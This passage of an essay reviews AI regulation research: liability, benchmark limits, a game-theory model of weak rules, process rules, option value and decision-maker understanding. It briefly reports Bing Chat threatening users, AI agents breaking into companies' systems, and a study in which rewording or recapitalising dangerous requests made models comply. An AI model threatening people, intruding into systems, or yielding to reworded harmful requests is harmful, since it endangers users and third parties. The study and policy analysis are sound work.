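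One of his examples is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. It punished people who exceeded their "authorized access" to a computer. In 1996 Congress extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. On a broad reading, an office worker who checked personal email against company policy could be violating the Act. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

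The example shows that a law can outlast the problem it was written to address. But the trouble came from the law's broad wording. Dickinson otherwise recommends such wording for fast-changing fields because courts can adapt it, though in this case they took 25 years to do so. The example may be a better argument against attaching prison sentences to vague phrases than against legislating early.

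Dickinson admits that AI strains the old law too. Someone who sues for negligence has to show what the defendant did wrong, which is difficult if a neural network mistook stopped cars for scenery and nobody can say why. He lists several possible responses: a court could leave the victim with the loss, presume that the company was careless unless it proves otherwise, or make it pay without proof of fault. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating an AI system as reasonable if it does less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems that do the same task. This is a comparator, like the careful driver in British law, and someone would have to measure the harm done both by the AI system and by the group it is compared with. Judges would therefore have to settle part of the safety concept even if legislators did nothing.

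Liability also works badly for the largest harms. No company could pay the damages from an attack that killed thousands, and a company that would go bankrupt either way has little financial reason to make the worst outcomes less likely. Many American steamboat owners couldn't pay damages after 1838 either. At least one danger already seems to meet Dickinson's own condition for acting, since AI agents have broken into real companies' systems.

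### Tests that can't certify safety

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators can't rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to approve a model before release. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can be confident that it will also protect them at 60, because they understand the physics. Nobody understands AI models well enough to draw a similar conclusion from a benchmark.

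To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and wrote each one in 20 slightly different ways. They gave all the versions to 11 models, which produced 35,200 answers. Sometimes just switching from lower to upper case made a model help with a request it had refused. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5% depending on the wording, and one model's varied by 20%. They conclude that approval based on benchmarks would "falsely certify unsafe systems".

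The models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models. A better objection is that drug regulators approve medicines without knowing how they work. Patients in a trial resemble the people who will take the drug, so the results usually carry over. AI testers could likewise collect real users' requests in their original wording.

That would help with accidents but much less with deliberate misuse, because attackers look for the unusual wording that works. Suppose a model wrongly answers one phrasing in 1,000. A tester who tries 20 phrasings at random has a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong, while an attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of getting an answer.

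Stanovsky and colleagues want governments to regulate without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Under their proposal, high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would need a human in charge and audits of real results, while low-risk uses, such as summarising documents, would need only warnings and information for users. Their evidence counts against approving a model because it passed a benchmark, but not against most other kinds of rule.

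### When weak rules make products less safe

A law that regulates only applications has a possible flaw, which Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe with a model from game theory. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and decides how safe to make it. A specialist firm then adapts it for some use, such as medicine, and can make it safer still. The two firms share the revenue. If they split it equally, the simplest version looks like this:

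developer's profit = S/2 − D²

specialist's profit = S/2 − (S − D)²

Here D is the level of safety when the developer hands over the model, and S is the level in the finished product. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each improvement costs more than the last.

Without regulation, the developer stops at a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist at 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. If the government requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, the developer can spend nothing on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than without the rule. A minimum of 0.38 would be worse, because the developer would still spend nothing and the specialist would stop at 0.38.

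Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over the split, and safety still fell from 0.50 to 0.49. They proved that for any fixed split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone makes the product less safe. This can't happen if the minimum is at least as high as the level the firms would have reached without regulation. Regulating both firms can benefit everyone. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety rises to 1 and each firm earns 0.25. They wouldn't reach this result without the rule, because neither could rely on the other to spend enough.

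The model assumes that safety is a single number that everyone can measure, that firms either obey the rule or leave the market, and that customers pay more for safety. The proofs also assume that costs rise with the square of the improvement. Researchers can't yet meet the first assumption for frontier AI, so the model can't show what happens when a rule uses a bad proxy. It is still a useful warning against setting a low minimum for applications alone when lawmakers are unsure what to require, but a poor argument for doing nothing, because the remedy in the model is to regulate the developer as well.

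### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think ignorance about AI is a reason to regulate it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it makes process rules more urgent.

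Opponents of waiting argue mainly that good evidence may not appear in the meantime. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company dealt with the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could help someone sue. A company that investigates its own product can therefore end up worse off in court than one that doesn't. Requiring every developer to document its risks would reduce the advantage of not investigating.

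Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules, including registers of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Another goal is to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions in their study had met this goal as of February 2025. Such comparisons could also strengthen the general law that Dickinson prefers.

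They also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, who helped organize British American Tobacco's campaign of denial as its head of research, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The history is a good reason to be suspicious when companies ask for more evidence, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong. Doctors already had strong evidence against smoking by the mid-1960s, while the case for some AI dangers still rests on theory and laboratory studies. These examples also come from industries where the alarm was justified, whereas the alarm over recombinant DNA mostly wasn't.

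Casper and colleagues underestimate the harm a bad proxy can do. They call the downside of registering models above a compute threshold "practically negligible", because they reason that the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. But a threshold can also miss dangerous models, as the states' threshold of 10^26 operations may now do, and officials could mistake an incomplete register for a complete one. Process rules can also produce documents from which officials learn very little.

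The two sides of this debate agree on more than they seem to. Casper and colleagues criticised an article by 17 researchers who wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. By 2025 the same 17 were recommending that governments encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also saw value in deciding in advance how to respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help novices make weapons could still agree on what the government should do if a trial shows that it can.

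### Losses that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions about whether to develop a natural area. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, when it may know more about the costs and benefits, but if it floods the valley now, it can't reverse the decision. Arrow and Fisher showed that being able to decide later has a value of its own, even for someone who cares only about the average outcome. A dam with benefits slightly greater than its costs could therefore be worth postponing.

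For AI, this usually favours delaying a dangerous release. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the numbers it runs on) and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A developer that holds such a model back for six months can still publish it afterwards.

But laws can be hard to undo as well. France took 37 years to abolish its thickness rule for boilers, and a company that closes because of a bad AI rule may never reopen. Acting early keeps a legislature's options open only if it can change the rule later.

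### Acting now, waiting or reviewing

All the numbers in this example are invented. Congress is considering a rule for models that score above a certain level on a test. The score is a doubtful proxy, with a 50% chance of tracking the real danger. If it does, the rule prevents $6 billion of harm a year, and if it doesn't, the rule prevents none. Either way, the rule costs $2 billion a year. After three years, researchers will know whether the proxy works, and if it doesn't, they will have found one that does. Congress compares three plans over ten years:

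1. Act now and never review the rule. A good proxy brings a net benefit of $40 billion (10 × 4) and a bad one a loss of $20 billion (10 × 2), for an average benefit of $10 billion.
2. Wait three years, then pass a rule that works. Seven years of benefits come to $28 billion (7 × 4).
3. Act now and review the rule after three years. The first three years bring a gain of $12 billion or a loss of $6 billion, an average gain of $3 billion. The next seven bring $28 billion, for a total of $31 billion.

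The review adds $21 billion to the value of acting now, because it lets Congress use what it has learned. This is a form of the option value that Arrow and Fisher described. The advantage over waiting is only $3 billion, and modest changes to the assumptions can reverse it:

| Assumption ($ billion, invented) | Act now, no review | Wait three years | Act now, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 28 | 31 |
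| The proxy has only a 25% chance of working | −5 | 28 | 26.5 |
| The review fixes a bad rule only half the time | 10 | 28 | 20.5 |
| Congress manages to pass a new rule or fix a bad one only half the time | 10 | 14 | 20.5 |
| The evidence takes six years to arrive if there is no rule | 10 | 16 | 31 |
| A bad rule also does $10 billion of permanent damage | 5 | 28 | 26 |

If Congress is certain to pass a good rule after waiting, acting now is better only if the review has at least an 86% chance of fixing a bad rule. That is a high bar for a legislature, but it would be odd for a Congress that reliably passes new laws to be unable to repair old ones. If Congress is equally reliable at both, acting now with a review is better than waiting at every level of reliability.

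A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless Congress renews it. If Congress acted only half the time, the clause would reduce the benefit from $20.5 billion to $17 billion, because good rules would expire as well as bad ones. It would probably be better to let an agency change the proxy, as the European Commission can with the EU's compute threshold.

A possible catastrophe can outweigh all of this. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a $1 trillion loss in the first three years, and a working rule would halve that chance. Acting now with a review is then worth $32.75 billion, compared with $28 billion for waiting, even if the proxy has only a 25% chance of working. But nobody knows how to estimate the chance of such a loss, and someone who assumes a large enough disaster can justify almost any precaution that might work.

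### Testing the people who decide

Whatever lawmakers choose, somebody has to decide whether each model is safe enough to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether that person understands the decision. Companies can support a release with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but AI can now draft a convincing one that nobody at the company really understands.

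The proposal adds two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available knowledge is good enough for this decision. Writing it involves checking whether the argument is consistent, whether evidence supports it, whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth, and whether it fits with what experts elsewhere have found.

In the second, the Personal Understanding Statement, decision-makers must show that they understand the safety argument, the system and its setting, the consequences of the decision, and the reasons for framing it that way. An assessor might give them a plausible but flawed AI-written argument to see whether they notice the flaw. They can rely on experts for some parts if they explain why they trust those experts. They must also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

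A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The team first asked whether the company should use the agent, but found serious objections it couldn't answer, so it moved to the more modest question of whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. The team devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody took them. The trial therefore shows that people can apply much of the method, but not that the tests would expose someone who doesn't understand a system.

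Lawmakers could impose a process duty without first settling what safety means. They could require the executive who approves a release to answer an auditor's questions without help from AI. An answer such as "we can't measure this risk, and the decision depends on it" would be a good reason to delay the release. The duty would be weaker in a large company, where the chief executive may trust a technical chief who trusts the engineers. An executive could also understand a risk and still accept more of it than the public would.
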